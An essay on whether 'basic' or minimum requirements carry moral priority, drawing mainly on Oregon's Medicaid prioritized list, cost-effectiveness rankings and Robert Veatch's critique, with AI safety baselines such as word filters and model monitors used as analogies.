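# Whether minimum or basic safety requirements for AI carry moral priority

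## What "basic" and "morally prior" mean

Safety rules for artificial intelligence often list a few measures that every developer of powerful systems must take, and call them "basic", "baseline" or "minimum requirements". Measures usually get onto such a list for practical reasons, because they are simple or cheap or because most companies already take them. Suppose a developer can pay for only one more measure before it releases a new model. It can buy the cheap filter that all its competitors use to block questions containing certain words, or it can build an expensive new kind of monitor that nobody has tried. The regulator lists the filter as "basic" and leaves the monitor off the list. The developer may well have a legal reason to pay for the filter first, but does it also have a moral one?

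A basic tier is a set of requirements that someone has singled out from a longer list as the minimum. A practical criterion is a non-moral basis for choosing that set, such as simplicity or cost. A requirement has moral priority over another if it has a standing claim to be met first, or at the other's expense, when people cannot meet both. The dispute is older in health care, where *Should Basic Care Get Priority?* (1991), a critique of Oregon's scheme for rationing treatment, questioned the common thought that "basic" care is also morally prior.

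A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry. A model doesn't have to be a particular size to qualify. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by what models can do, with no threshold for the computing power used in training, and lets the boundary move with the technology. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or severity of harm from a model, including protection against theft. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, uses the word more narrowly, for technical defences against people who try to extract dangerous answers: training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring its reasoning before it answers. A baseline is the basic tier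 of safeguards that a law, standard or company policy sets for frontier models. The word is used similarly in computer security, where NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a baseline as a predefined set of controls that each organisation uses as a starting point and then tailors.

### Senses of "basic"

Sometimes "basic" means simple to carry out. Since 1997 health planners in poorer countries have sorted emergency care for women in childbirth into a basic and a comprehensive level, separated mainly by surgery, according to Moxon, Wharton-Smith and colleagues (2025), in *A Delphi process to build consensus on revised Emergency Obstetric and Newborn*. A basic clinic can inject antibiotics, remove a placenta by hand and resuscitate a newborn. It cannot perform a caesarean, which the World Health Organization counts as essential treatment for obstructed labour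 and eclampsia because it can avert fatal complications, as *Cesarean section in sub-Saharan Africa* points out. So the treatment a woman in obstructed labour most needs is outside the basic level. The levels can also be redrawn without changing how dangerous obstructed labour is. Of the 113 experts who completed the study by Moxon and colleagues, 88% backed a scheme of three levels. In AI, a word filter is basic in this sense, because a programmer can write one in an afternoon.

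Other measures are basic because they come first in time. A nurse takes a patient's blood pressure before a doctor decides on treatment, and an AI developer tests a model before release and watches how people use it afterwards. Taking the blood pressure first doesn't make it more important than the treatment.

A precondition differs from an early step, though people often confuse the two. A hospital must match a donor's blood to the patient's before a transfusion, since the wrong blood can kill. An AI developer must protect a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters. A precondition inherits some importance from whatever depends on it but has none of its own, so matching blood for a transfusion that no patient needs achieves nothing.

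Priority can also depend on cost. *Needs assessment in long-term care* sets out Norway's principles for such care, which rank a measure higher the fewer resources it uses, though officials must weigh this against the severity of the person's condition and the expected benefit. The AI counterpart might be a line in a model's standing instructions telling it to refuse questions about weapons, which costs almost nothing.

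Low cost is easy to confuse with cost-effectiveness, which is the cost of a measure divided by its benefit. A lower ratio is better, so an expensive measure can be more cost-effective than a cheap one. *Should Basic Care Get Priority?* interprets Oregon's scheme as defining basic care by this ratio. In an invented AI example, a word filter costs $10,000 a year and stops two dangerous exchanges, while a second model that screens every answer costs $1 million and stops a thousand. The filter costs $5,000 for each exchange it stops, and the screening model costs $1,000. Rule-makers would therefore put the filter in the basic tier if they chose by low cost, but the screening model if they chose by cost-effectiveness.

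"Basic" can also mean already in common use. In *Equity of Access to Health Care*, Daniels (1982) examined proposals to guarantee everyone a "decent basic minimum" of care. One economist had specified this minimum by borrowing a list of services from a 1973 statute. Daniels asked why the list included some services and excluded others, such as dental care, and found neither a principle nor a fair procedure behind it. He considered a possible reply, that a decent minimum is whatever the average person in a society gets, so the worst-off have no complaint if they get the same. He saw a healthy pragmatism in this, but wanted an account of what justice requires, which average practice cannot supply.

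Some AI safety documents are similarly based on what companies already do. FAR.AI built its *Minimal Standard for Safeguards* entirely from defences that developers already run, and says that passing it does not certify a model as secure. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) collects what twelve companies' published policies share. But common practice may be a poor guide to what matters. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study which found that AI companies had done best at keeping earlier voluntary commitments on measures such as watermarking, which marks content as machine-made, and worst on protecting model weights. A basic tier drawn from common practice would therefore include watermarking well before protection of the weights, even though other safeguards depend on that protection.

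Finally, "basic" can mean most important. *What should count as basic health care?* uses the word this way. It argues that if people have a right to some kinds of care and not to others, it must be because some kinds are more essential, and it bases the difference on levels of human need. Daniels also has a basic tier, which contains the services that keep or restore normal functioning, ranked by how much their absence would narrow the range of life plans open to a person. In AI, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe companies that added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Those safeguards are basic in this sense because of the harm at stake, regardless of their cost or how few companies had used them before.

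Only this last sense is a moral one. Someone can grant that a measure is simple, early, cheap or common and still ask, without any confusion, whether anybody ought to put it first. It is much harder to grant that people's most serious needs depend on a measure and then to ask whether that counts in its favour. (Even "important" has to mean important to the people whom the measure protects. A safeguard can matter enormously to a company's reputation and hardly at all to anyone else.)

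Cost-effectiveness is harder to classify. Sandman (2017), in *Prioritising, Ranking and Resource Implementation*, treats it as an ethical consideration because it concerns how much value reaches people. This seems correct but incomplete. The benefit side of the ratio has moral content, but the ratio doesn't measure who benefits or how badly off they were before. Good value is therefore one moral reason among several, and calling something good value is different from claiming that it comes first.

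### Senses of "priority"

"Priority" is just as ambiguous. In its weakest sense it means "done first", but readers easily take it to mean more. NIST's *Unofficial Markup SP 800-53, Revision 4, Appendix D*, a draft catalogue of security controls for US federal computer systems, gave each control a priority code from P1 to P3. The codes governed only the order of installation, so that controls on which others depend would go in early. NIST warned against using them to choose controls, and added that following the order guaranteed no particular level of protection until every control in the plan was in place. A control's code also did not determine whether it was part of the minimum. Penetration testing, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weak points, was P1 but appeared only in the baseline for high-impact systems. Continuous monitoring was P3, the last to go in, but appeared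 in all three baselines, including the lowest. NIST later proposed dropping the codes, partly because people were misinterpreting their intent.

Funding something first is different from doing it first. A hospital can set aside money in January for operations it will perform in October.

Priority can also be a matter of weight. *The Ethical Basis of Severity as a Priority Setting Criterion in Healthcare* explains that in several European health systems, the more severe the illness, the more society will pay for the same gain in health. If a country pays up to €50,000 for an extra year of good health when the illness is mild and up to €100,000 when it is grave, patients with the grave illness have priority, but the country still won't fund a treatment for them that costs €150,000 per healthy year. This is weighted priority, in which large enough competing claims can outweigh the higher one.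 Lexical priority is the extreme form, in which no gain on the lower requirement can justify any loss on the higher one.

Whether anyone may waive a requirement is a separate question from how highly it ranks. A fire inspector may have no power to excuse any hospital from putting up exit signs, yet no one thinks exit signs outrank operating theatres. Conversely, life-saving treatment comes near the top of anyone's ranking, but the patient can refuse it. An AI regulator who calls a filter a "priority" could mean that it outranks other requirements, that nobody may waive it, or only that developers should install it before the monitor.

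### From a ranking to a budget

A moral ranking does not by itself determine how to divide a budget. Sandman's analysis starts with five treatments, A to E, ranked by social value. For each treatment, there are 100 patients who need it, and treating all of them costs €100,000. The total budget is €300,000. One method funds the treatments in order of rank until the money runs out. Another gives every treatment a share of the money, with smaller shares for lower ranks.

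| Rank | Treatment | Patients treated, funding from the top | Patients treated, shares by rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | B | 100 | 80 |
| 3 | C | 100 | 60 |
| 4 | D | 0 | 40 |
| 5 | E | 0 | 20 |

Both methods respect the same ranking, spend the same sum and treat 300 people. If the ranking is sound, Sandman strongly favours funding from the top, because sharing turns away 20 patients who need B and 40 who need C in order to treat 60 people whose treatments the system ranks as less important. The preference depends on this argument as well as on the ranking.

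Real rankings contain mistakes because of vague criteria, missing evidence or inconsistency. Sandman therefore sees some merit in a compromise that relaxes the ranking only around the cut-off. In a second example, there are 40 patients at each rank and one misplaced treatment on either side of the cut-off, and the compromise treats 32 patients at rank three and 8 at rank four. Sandman estimates that this would produce at most 16 errors, against 20 under funding from the top. That estimate looks too low. The 20 errors are ten patients at rank three whose treatment belonged lower down and ten at rank four who miss a treatment that belonged higher up. The compromise leaves most of those errors in place and adds new ones, and if patients are picked at random, about 28 would be wrongly treated or wrongly left out. The compromise helps only where doctors can tell which patients the ranking has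 misplaced. Sandman makes a similar point about patients who differ from the average of their group.

Two further reasons for sharing are not part of the ranking. Patients with milder conditions may return to work and so help pay for everyone's care, and the public may accept rationing more readily if every group gets something. Sandman gives both reasons some weight but sees a double standard in them, because a health system that cares about these things should include them openly in the ranking where it can.

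Economists raise a more basic objection, that whole programmes are the wrong things to rank. Donaldson and Mitton (2020), in *Health economics and emergence from COVID-19 lockdown*, imagine a service so short of money that it must choose between heart surgery and hip replacements. They argue that the service should ask what the next pound would achieve in each. If it would do more good in heart surgery, money should move there from hip replacements. But surgeons treat the patients with most to gain first, so each pound moved does a little less good in heart surgery and its loss does a little more harm in hip replacements. The transfers should stop when the last pound does equal good in both. Heart surgery can therefore be the more valuable programme overall even when the next pound would do no more good there. The method assumes that the aim is the greatest total benefit, which many people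 reject. However, someone who gives extra weight to the sickest can include that weight when measuring benefits, and will still need to compare what the next pound would achieve in each programme.

The same goes for the developer with the filter and the monitor. The first $100,000 spent on filtering might stop most careless misuse, while a second $100,000, spent on a longer list of forbidden words, might stop almost nothing more. That second $100,000 could do more good if spent on the untried monitor, even if everyone agrees that having no filter would be more dangerous than having no monitor.

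## What Oregon's cost-based list of basic care produced

In 1990 Oregon tried to compare what a dollar would achieve across nearly all of medicine, and to use the result to decide which care was basic. The plan grew out of a dispute over Medicaid, the health insurance that US states run for poor people, partly with federal money. Oregon's legislature stopped Medicaid payments for organ transplants in 1987. Later that year Coby Howard, a seven-year-old boy with leukaemia, died after Medicaid refused to pay for a bone marrow transplant. John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor who presided over the state senate, responded by arguing that thousands of poor Oregonians could not get even basic care, rather than by campaigning for transplants (Perry and Hotze, 2011, *Oregon's Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services*).

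Oregon's Medicaid programme covered a full range of services, but only for people with incomes below 58% of the federal poverty line. Callahan (1991) pointed out in *The Oregon Initiative* that the state was therefore already rationing care by income.

A 1989 law reversed this arrangement by extending Medicaid to everyone below the poverty line but covering fewer services. An independent commission would rank the services from most to least important, and the legislature would decide how far down the list to fund. Legislators could not change the order. They also could not save money by paying doctors less, as Bodenheimer (1997) explains in *The Oregon Health Plan*. Elderly, blind and disabled people kept their existing cover, so the risk of losing services fell on the poor mothers and children already in the programme. Callahan thought this was a serious flaw, though partly offset by the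 other mothers and children who would gain cover.

### The formula and two treatments

The Oregon Health Services Commission's *Prioritization of Health Services* (1991) defines basic health care as "a floor beneath which no person should fall". That sounds like a moral standard, but the commission's first method for finding the floor was a division sum. For each pairing of a condition with a treatment, it calculated:

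**cost of the treatment ÷ (gain in quality of life × years the gain lasts)**

The commission scored quality of life from 0 for death to 1 for full health. It surveyed 1,001 Oregonians by telephone about how bad they thought various symptoms and disabilities were. On the resulting scale, a year of chronic pain or similar discomfort counted as 0.747 of a healthy year (Baker 1999, *Cost-Effectiveness Articles*). Doctors then estimated how likely each outcome was with and without treatment. Suppose a treatment restores 90% of patients to full health and leaves 10% in chronic pain, while everyone who goes untreated stays in pain. The average quality of life is about 0.975 with treatment and 0.747 without, a gain of about 0.23. If the gain lasts ten years, the average patient gains about 2.3 quality-adjusted years. Treatments with a low cost per quality-adjusted year ranked near the top of the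 list.

The commission released its ranking of some 1,600 services in May 1990. David Hadorn, a physician whose own classification of treatments the commission had considered, gave the formula's inputs for several of these services in a 1991 paper, *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon*. Two of them, tooth capping and appendectomy, show how the formula worked. Dentists cap a tooth when decay has exposed, or nearly exposed, its pulp. An appendectomy removes an inflamed appendix before it kills the patient.

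| | Tooth cap | Appendectomy |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $38.10 | $5,744 |
| Gain in quality of life | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| Years the gain lasts | 4 | 48 |
| Quality-adjusted years gained | 0.32 | 46.56 |
| Cost per quality-adjusted year | about $119 | about $123 |
| Place on the list | 371 | 377 |

(Baker has $122 for the appendectomy. The inputs in the table are rounded.)

By the formula, the appendectomy does about 145 times as much good as the tooth cap and costs about 150 times as much, so their benefit per dollar is almost the same. For the price of one appendectomy, the state could cap 150 teeth, and the formula puts the total benefit to those 150 patients slightly above the benefit of saving one patient's life.

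Later accounts differ on how tooth caps and appendectomies compared. *The desire to revise a priority list based on cost-effectiveness* (Baron and Ubel, 2001) puts them in about the same part of the list, while Perry and Hotze write that Oregon might have covered tooth caps but not emergency appendectomies. The ranks are compatible with both accounts. Tooth caps ranked only six places higher on a list of 1,600, so the legislature would have had to draw its funding line between the two to cover one without the other. The commission withdrew the list before sending it to the legislature, so no line was drawn.

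The list had other odd rankings besides tooth caps. DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the programme, recall in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that correcting teeth displaced by thumb-sucking ranked above moderately expensive, moderately effective treatments for very serious illnesses. All the commissioners, both doctors and laypeople, found that the list conflicted with their own judgement. DiPrete and Coffman conclude that the formula could measure the cost of curing a condition but not the importance of curing it. This is slightly overstated. The formula does count importance, scoring an appendectomy at 0.97 and a tooth cap at 0.08, but it allows a low enough price to make up for any lack of importance.

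### Rescue or bad data

Hadorn's explanation was that cost-effectiveness leaves out the rule of rescue, the ethicist Albert Jonsen's 1986 term for the pull people feel to save an identifiable person whose life is in danger. *Resource allocation in the Covid-19 health crisis* traces the idea from Jonsen to Hadorn. Jonsen observed that people will let officials weigh costs when a treatment only improves life, but resist when it saves life. If Hadorn was right, better figures would not have made Oregon's list acceptable, because people would still have refused to put dental care for many patients ahead of saving one person's life.

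The rule describes how people respond, and showing that they ought to respond that way requires a further argument. Jonsen himself thought the imperative to rescue had great moral significance but could also grow into a compulsion "more instinctive than rational", as quoted in *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue*.

Other critics blamed the data. Budetti (1991), in *Medicaid Rationing in Oregon*, objected that the commission had treated the prices billed to Medicaid as costs, and that research on what most treatments achieve was rudimentary. The survey had also asked the general public how bad various disabilities were, rather than the people who had them. The commission itself found few conclusive studies of outcomes, and hardly any of what happens to untreated patients, so it relied mainly on the experience of Oregon's doctors. It also did not count later savings, such as those from hospital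 stays that early treatment prevents.

David Eddy, a prominent analyst of medical evidence, took a view between these two. According to the letter *Cost Containment in Oregon*, he blamed errors in the cost data and loosely defined states of health, but also the omission of values such as the rule of rescue. But he defended the general method. By Baker's account, he thought it odd to reject an analysis for its surprising results, since nobody who already knew the right order would need it.

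The two treatments in the table suggest that the data mattered a great deal, though not always in the direction critics assumed. The scale stops at 1, so an appendectomy can bring a gain of 0.97 only if almost every untreated patient dies. But some people survive appendicitis without surgery. If a third of untreated patients survived in good health, the gain would shrink to about 0.64 and the cost per quality-adjusted year would rise to about $187. More accurate data would therefore move the appendectomy further below the tooth cap.

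The figure for the tooth cap is more doubtful. A gain of 0.08 implies that twelve or thirteen years with an untreated tooth are as bad as losing one year of life. In a survey that Baron and Ubel describe, people rated life with a pea-sized cyst on the hand, which hurts slightly about once a month, at 92 on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (perfect health). That is a loss of the same size for an even milder condition. Baron and Ubel think that people exaggerate small harms when they use such scales. If the true gain from a tooth cap were 0.01, its cost per quality-adjusted year would be over $950, far above the appendectomy's. Cheap treatments for minor conditions are especially sensitive to such mistakes, because an error of a few hundredths can multiply their apparent value several times.

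Baron and Ubel also tested whether people would object to a list based entirely on their own judgements. They asked 70 people to rate how much good 16 treatments did, taking the price into account, then turned each person's ratings into a ranking and asked whether anything was in the wrong place. Forty-seven wanted changes, and they tended to move up treatments that were expensive or brought large benefits. The researchers suggest that people weigh both cost and benefit when they rate a treatment, but look mostly at the benefit when they read down a list. The effect was small, with average correlations of about 0.1 between a treatment's cost or benefit and the wish to move it up. It still counts against the idea that bad data explain all of the hostility to Oregon's list, since nobody in the experiment could blame the commission's data. It also gives a less flattering explanation than Hadorn's,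 which is that some of the critics may have stopped thinking about the price.

*Oregon's medicaid ranking and cost-effectiveness*, by Tengs, Meyer and colleagues (1996), provides the most direct evidence on the data. They compared four of Oregon's lists with economists' published cost-effectiveness estimates, and then with Oregon's own. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one list reverses the other.

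| List | Correlation with published estimates | Correlation with Oregon's own estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | −0.08 | 0.99 |
| 1991 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| 1992 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| 1993 | 0.24 | −0.03 |

The 1990 list, which was supposed to rank care by cost-effectiveness, matched Oregon's own figures almost perfectly but had essentially no relation to economists' estimates. The later lists, which the commission based largely on judgement, were somewhat closer to those estimates.

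This badly weakens the claim that Oregon refuted cost-based ranking, because the ranking the commission rejected was based on poor estimates and Oregon never tried the method with good ones. But the study doesn't show that the method is sound. Baron and Ubel give an example that involves no errors. One treatment costs $100 and adds a hundredth of a healthy year, and another costs $10,000 and adds a whole one. Both cost $10,000 per healthy year, so a correct ranking puts them side by side. Anyone who thinks a large benefit to one person should come before tiny benefits to a hundred others is objecting to the method itself. Perry and Hotze report that the ethicist Robert Veatch had a related worry, that a commission dominated by doctors would lean too far towards strict utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest total benefit regardless of how it is distributed.

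### The revised list and the funding line

The commission started again by sorting services into 17 broad categories. Each commissioner scored every category from 1 to 10 on its value to society, its value to a person who needed it, and how essential it was to a basic package. A commissioner might give infertility treatment 10 for value to the individual, 2 for value to society and 1 as part of a basic package. The commissioners also set a weight for each criterion, and staff averaged the weighted scores.

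Treatments that prevent death and bring full recovery, such as appendectomy, came first, and maternity care came second. Fillings for decayed teeth were in the tenth category, and treatments that achieve little or nothing, such as medicine for viral warts, were in the last. Within most categories, the commission ranked services by how much they benefited the average patient, without dividing by cost. The commissioners then moved items by hand where the order seemed unreasonable to them. They considered cost when making these changes, but a low price could no longer automatically place a tooth cap level with an appendectomy.

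This method was partly circular. The commission ranked care to find out which care was basic, but one of the three things it scored was how essential each category was to basic care. The scores therefore recorded the commissioners' view of what was basic and could not independently justify it, though they drew on 47 community meetings about what Oregonians valued and may well have been sensible.

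The new list had 709 items. In 1991 the legislature raised Medicaid spending by 10% and funded everything down to item 587, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Oregon's New Medical Plan Seeks to Ration Treatment*. Surgery for a slipped disc, item 588, was the first treatment left out. The cut-off depended on that year's budget as well as the ranking, so the surgery's exclusion didn't prove that patients had a weaker moral claim to it than to item 587. State senators declined to accept the same cut-off for their own health insurance. Ellen Pinney, who led a coalition of labour, senior citizens' and other groups, asked why legislators would not accept for themselves what they called an adequate level of care for everyone. The senators' refusal suggests that they didn't regard the funded services as all that a person could reasonably want. It doesn't show that the state funded too few services,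 since an employer may reasonably offer more than a minimum.

### Callahan's guaranteed package

Callahan foresaw a problem that no improvement in the ranking could remove. The commission could follow a fair procedure and still leave out a treatment that some people need to survive, such as an organ transplant. If the state accepts that result, it may deny people care they have a right to. If it overrules the result, it admits that the procedure does not settle what is fair, and every other group whose treatment was left out will ask for an exception.

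Callahan's solution was to define a basic package of care, guarantee it to everyone regardless of ability to pay, and then rank only the other treatments the state might cover. He acknowledged that, to be affordable, the package would have to exclude some important but expensive treatments for acute illness. He also worried about a looser version, in which the state exempted one treatment after another from the ranking until nobody took the ranking seriously. On balance, he supported Oregon's plan even without the guarantee, because waiting for an ideal system would leave many poor people without cover.

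The proposal improves on Oregon's single list by separating the decision about what the state owes everyone from the task of spending the rest of the money well. If appendectomies are in the package, no quantity of cheap dental work can displace them. But someone still has to choose what goes into the package. Affordability can't be the only criterion, because the state could then leave out a treatment merely for being expensive, and transplants like Coby Howard's might be excluded. Since the guarantee protects included treatments from comparison with other care, including a treatment requires a better reason than ranking it does.

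### The list since 1992

In 1992 the federal Department of Health and Human Services, whose permission Oregon needed, rejected the plan, saying it discriminated against disabled people. If the quality-of-life scale counts a year in chronic pain as 0.747 of a healthy year, then saving someone who will live in pain counts for about a quarter less than saving someone who will be well. The commission reluctantly dropped the telephone survey. Its 1993 list relied mainly on how much a treatment improved five-year survival and on the commissioners' judgement. According to Bodenheimer, 85% of the items still stayed in almost the same place.

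The federal government then approved the plan, which began in February 1994 and added more than 100,000 people to Medicaid within three years. Leaving out the low-ranked services paid for only a small part of this expansion. DiPrete and Coffman report that the funded items account for about 90% of what the whole list would cost, because much of the most expensive care ranks high. Budetti had predicted similarly small savings, based on actuaries' estimates that even the harshest cuts then under discussion would save only about 17%.

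In 2006 the commission replaced its method with one that sorted services into nine categories, weighted from 100 for maternity and newborn care down to 1 for inconsequential care. To score a service, it added up points for the harm that the condition does to patients and to others, then multiplied the total by the category's weight, the treatment's effectiveness and the share of patients who need it. It used cost only to break ties. For example, a preventive service in a category weighted 95 might get 6 points for harm, and a treatment for a fatal disease in a category weighted 40 might get 18. If both get 4 points for effectiveness and every patient needs them, the preventive service scores 2,280 and the treatment scores 2,880, so the treatment ranks higher despite its category's lower weight.

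This is weighted priority. The 1991 method was closer to lexical priority, since every service in a higher category started out above every service in a lower one, however small its benefit, and only the commissioners' adjustments could change that. The Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* reports that the commission adjusted fewer than 5% of items by hand under the new method, compared with over 70% under the previous one. The new formula therefore fits the commissioners' judgements better, though this doesn't show that those judgements were right.

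The list still exists, but it no longer limits care for members under 21 and some under 26. They can get any service that is medically necessary and appropriate, wherever it ranks, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritized List*. In early 2026 the health authority backed a bill to remove the list from state law. The federal waiver that allows Oregon to depart from the usual Medicaid rules expires at the end of the year, and the authority wanted state law to match federal requirements. Former governor Kitzhaber and the organisations that manage care for the programme opposed the bill. It died in committee in February, according to Willamette Week's *Bill to Alter Oregon Health Plan "Is Dead," Sponsor Says*.

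The list therefore stayed in state law, but the authority said it would restructure it administratively as far as federal rules required and keep what it could. The bill's sponsor did not rule out further legislation in 2027.

By July 2026 the programme covered 1.4 million people and was short of money again, with a gap of $421 million in the next two-year budget, according to KLCC's *Oregon eyes $421 million in Medicaid cuts*. An advisory group gave the governor more than 40 savings options. Those that KLCC describes include limiting visits, paying providers less and cutting benefits that federal law makes optional, but none would move the line up the list. Ending dental care for adults would save nearly $88 million, but few in the group supported it, and members feared that people would go to emergency rooms instead.

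## The argument that basic care is not morally prior

In *Should Basic Care Get Priority?*, Robert Veatch, who had worried about utilitarianism on Oregon's commission, questioned the belief that basic care comes first, given what people usually mean by "basic". He also objected that Oregon, by relying on cost-effectiveness, paid too little attention to justice and other ethical principles.

The belief was common well beyond Oregon. In 1994 an article in Health Progress, a Catholic health-care magazine, described people who saw nothing immoral in a tiered health system. They were sure that ethics required access to basic care but not to comprehensive services, although nobody had defined either term. It is hard to see how they could know this unless "basic care" already meant "whatever care we owe one another".

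### The argument in steps

One way to set out the argument is this:

1. Many people believe that basic care has moral priority over other care.
2. People usually define basic care by a criterion such as simplicity, order in time, low cost or cost-effectiveness.
3. On such a definition, the belief is true only if care that meets the criterion has moral priority over care that doesn't.
4. For each of these criteria, some care that meets it has no moral priority over some care that doesn't.
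5. So, on the usual definitions, care does not have moral priority just because it is basic.

Veatch identified the belief in step 1 and objected to cost-effectiveness, which is one part of step 4. The rest of the argument, including the list of criteria and most of the counterexamples below, is a reconstruction.

Step 3 contains the bridging premise, the moral claim needed to get from "this care is basic" to "this care comes first". People easily overlook it. If a health minister says that clinic visits should come before surgery because they are cheap, somebody will ask why cheap things should come first, but fewer people will ask if the minister's reason is that the visits are basic. An AI regulator who calls a word filter basic because it is cheap, and then says developers ought to buy it first, needs the same premise.

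Veatch had found a premise of this kind before, in *From Fae to Schroeder*. In late 1984 surgeons gave a baboon's heart to a newborn known as Baby Fae, and a few weeks later another team gave an artificial heart to 52-year-old William Schroeder. Critics objected to spending hundreds of thousands of dollars on such operations while other people went without preventive care and care for mothers and children. Veatch replied that even if the money would do more good in primary care, it doesn't follow that it should go there, because that conclusion relies on a "hidden moral premise" that policy should produce the greatest total benefit however it is distributed.

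Veatch rejected this premise in favour of an egalitarian one, which he drew from the Judeo-Christian tradition. He held that everyone should, as far as possible, have an equal opportunity for health, and that if resources run short they should go to the worst-off. On this view, primary care comes first only if the people who miss it would be worse off than those who miss the operations. Both heart patients were dying, so Veatch thought they had a stronger claim than people who would gain only slightly from primary care. Of the two, he favoured Baby Fae, because Schroeder had already had decades of reasonably good health.

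This test is less favourable to advanced surgery than Veatch's example suggests. Primary care includes vaccination and care in pregnancy, and some infants who miss these die. Those infants end up as badly off as Baby Fae, who died about three weeks after her operation. But the comparison depends on when it is made. Before an outbreak, each unvaccinated child faces only a small risk and so hardly seems to be among the worst-off, but afterwards a few of them plainly are. Veatch's principle doesn't settle whether a patient who is already dying should be compared with the children at risk before an outbreak or with the few who are badly off after it.

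The conclusion in step 5 is modest. Many vaccines are simple, cheap and cost-effective, and they may well deserve to come first, but the reason could be that they prevent deaths.

### Testing the bridging premise

A counterexample can show that a criterion doesn't always give priority, but not that the criterion counts for nothing, since something weightier may have outweighed it. Finding out whether it counts at all requires comparing two cases that differ only in that criterion.

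Simplicity fails both tests. A nurse can wash the wax out of an ear in a few minutes, while a surgical team may need hours to repair a torn aorta, yet nobody thinks the ear should come first if a hospital can treat only one patient. Now suppose two patients will die without treatment, and their treatments are equally likely to work and take the same money and staff time. One patient needs an infusion that any nurse can set up, and the other needs a procedure with a dozen delicate stages. The first patient has no better claim than the second. In practice, simple treatments often cost less and are less likely to go wrong. These are good reasons to favour them, but a complicated treatment with the same advantages would deserve the same preference.

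Coming earlier in a course of treatment does not give care moral priority either. Doctors call the treatment they normally try first "first-line". A cream may be first-line for mild acne, while a patient with leukaemia may need a third-line drug after two others have failed, but the acne patient does not have the stronger claim to treatment. Within one person's care, an early step can matter a lot if later steps depend on it, but that is no reason to put one patient's early step ahead of another patient's late one. Sometimes the late step should take priority. For example, people who stop tuberculosis treatment halfway can relapse with a resistant strain, so a clinic that is short of drugs has good reason to finish the courses it has begun before it starts new ones.

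Low cost fails the first test in the same way. A $10 tube of cream for athlete's foot costs far less than a $10,000 course of antivenom, but a clinic that can provide only one should treat the snakebite. Low cost does better as a tie-breaker. If either of two drugs would cure a patient, the clinic should buy the cheaper one, because it can spend the difference on somebody else. If the saving could never help anyone, the lower price would be no reason to prefer the drug. So low cost seems to matter only as part of cost-effectiveness.

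Cost-effectiveness is harder to dismiss, and Veatch's reasons for resisting it are clearest in his discussion of kidney transplants. The US allocated kidneys by giving points to patients on the waiting list. In *Equality, Justice, and Rightness in Allocating Health Care*, Veatch counted 12 of the original formula's 48 points as serving medical benefit, because they rewarded a close tissue match, which makes a transplant more likely to succeed. He counted the rest, such as points for urgency and waiting time, as serving fairness. A revised formula gave about two-thirds of the points to medical benefit. Black and Hispanic patients were harder to match, partly because laboratories more often failed to identify some of their tissue markers, so the revision made it harder for them to get a kidney.

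Suppose, to use invented figures, that a $120,000 kidney transplant would give a well-matched patient twelve more years of life. It would give ten to a poorly matched patient, who is sicker and has waited longer. A year of life then costs $10,000 for the first patient and $12,000 for the second, so cost-effectiveness favours the first. It also favours every well-matched patient who joins the list later, so the second patient may die waiting. Veatch would give the kidney to the second patient, who is worse off.

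Unlike the other counterexamples, this one depends on a disputed view of justice. Someone who wants health services to maximize years of life will still repair the aorta before washing out the ear, but will give the kidney to the well-matched patient.

Veatch's paper responded to another ethicist, James Childress, who held that medical benefit can itself be a criterion of fairness. Veatch thought this conflated benefit with fairness. In his view, officials who favour patients with good matches should admit that they are giving up some fairness to get more benefit. He also took the much stronger position that no amount of benefit can outweigh a claim of justice. Otherwise, he argued, a large enough benefit would justify forcing people to take part in medical experiments. That doesn't follow, because a person can regard the right to refuse such experiments as absolute and still think that a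 large gain in years of life should sometimes decide who gets a kidney. In any case, the objection to Oregon needs only the weaker claim that justice matters in addition to total benefit.

A defender of basic care could weaken the claim from "always" to "usually". Perhaps the care people need most tends to be simple and cheap, so planners can use simplicity and low cost as rough signs of importance. This may be true in many places, particularly where people lack clean water or vaccines. But it is a factual claim, which planners would have to check for each list. They would also have to ignore these signs whenever they could see that a complicated treatment met the greater need.

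### Replies in defence of basic care

People who want to maximise health benefits can reply to Veatch that cost-effectiveness is a moral criterion, because it ensures that each dollar buys as much health as possible and that a year of healthy life counts equally whoever gets it. They can also point out that fairness can reduce the total benefit. In the kidney example, giving 100 kidneys to poorly matched patients would produce 1,000 years of life instead of 1,200, and the people who would have lived those extra 200 years would lose something too. Veatch's argument doesn't refute this view, but it does show that a government which ranks care by cost-effectiveness owes the public an argument for maximising benefit, and that calling the result "basic" doesn't provide one.

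A similar question comes up in dentistry. *Pandemic Considerations on Essential Oral Health Care* proposes a definition of "essential" care, which it argues any health system must provide. The definition includes urgent treatment, which would cover a dangerous abscess, and an agreed set of safe, cost-effective measures for the most prevalent oral problems. But prevalence measures how many people have a problem, not how badly it affects each of them. A rare condition that slowly disfigures the face might not count as prevalent or urgent, and a patient who has it could reasonably ask why a common condition gives someone a stronger claim to care.

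David Ozar replies differently, by giving "basic" a moral meaning from the start. In *What should count as basic health care?* he first explains why certain levels of need matter morally, then asks which health-care needs belong to them, given a society's resources. On this definition, the bridging premise is close to a truism, because it means that care for people's most essential needs comes before other care. Veatch's doubts about the usual definitions do not apply to this one.

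The general claim that basic care meets essential needs may not hold for a particular list of services. If a ministry picks twenty services because they are cheap, it has to show that those services meet essential needs before it can defend the list on that ground. Even a correct ranking of needs doesn't determine how to rank treatments, because medicine may be able to do little about a person's greatest need and much more about a lesser one.

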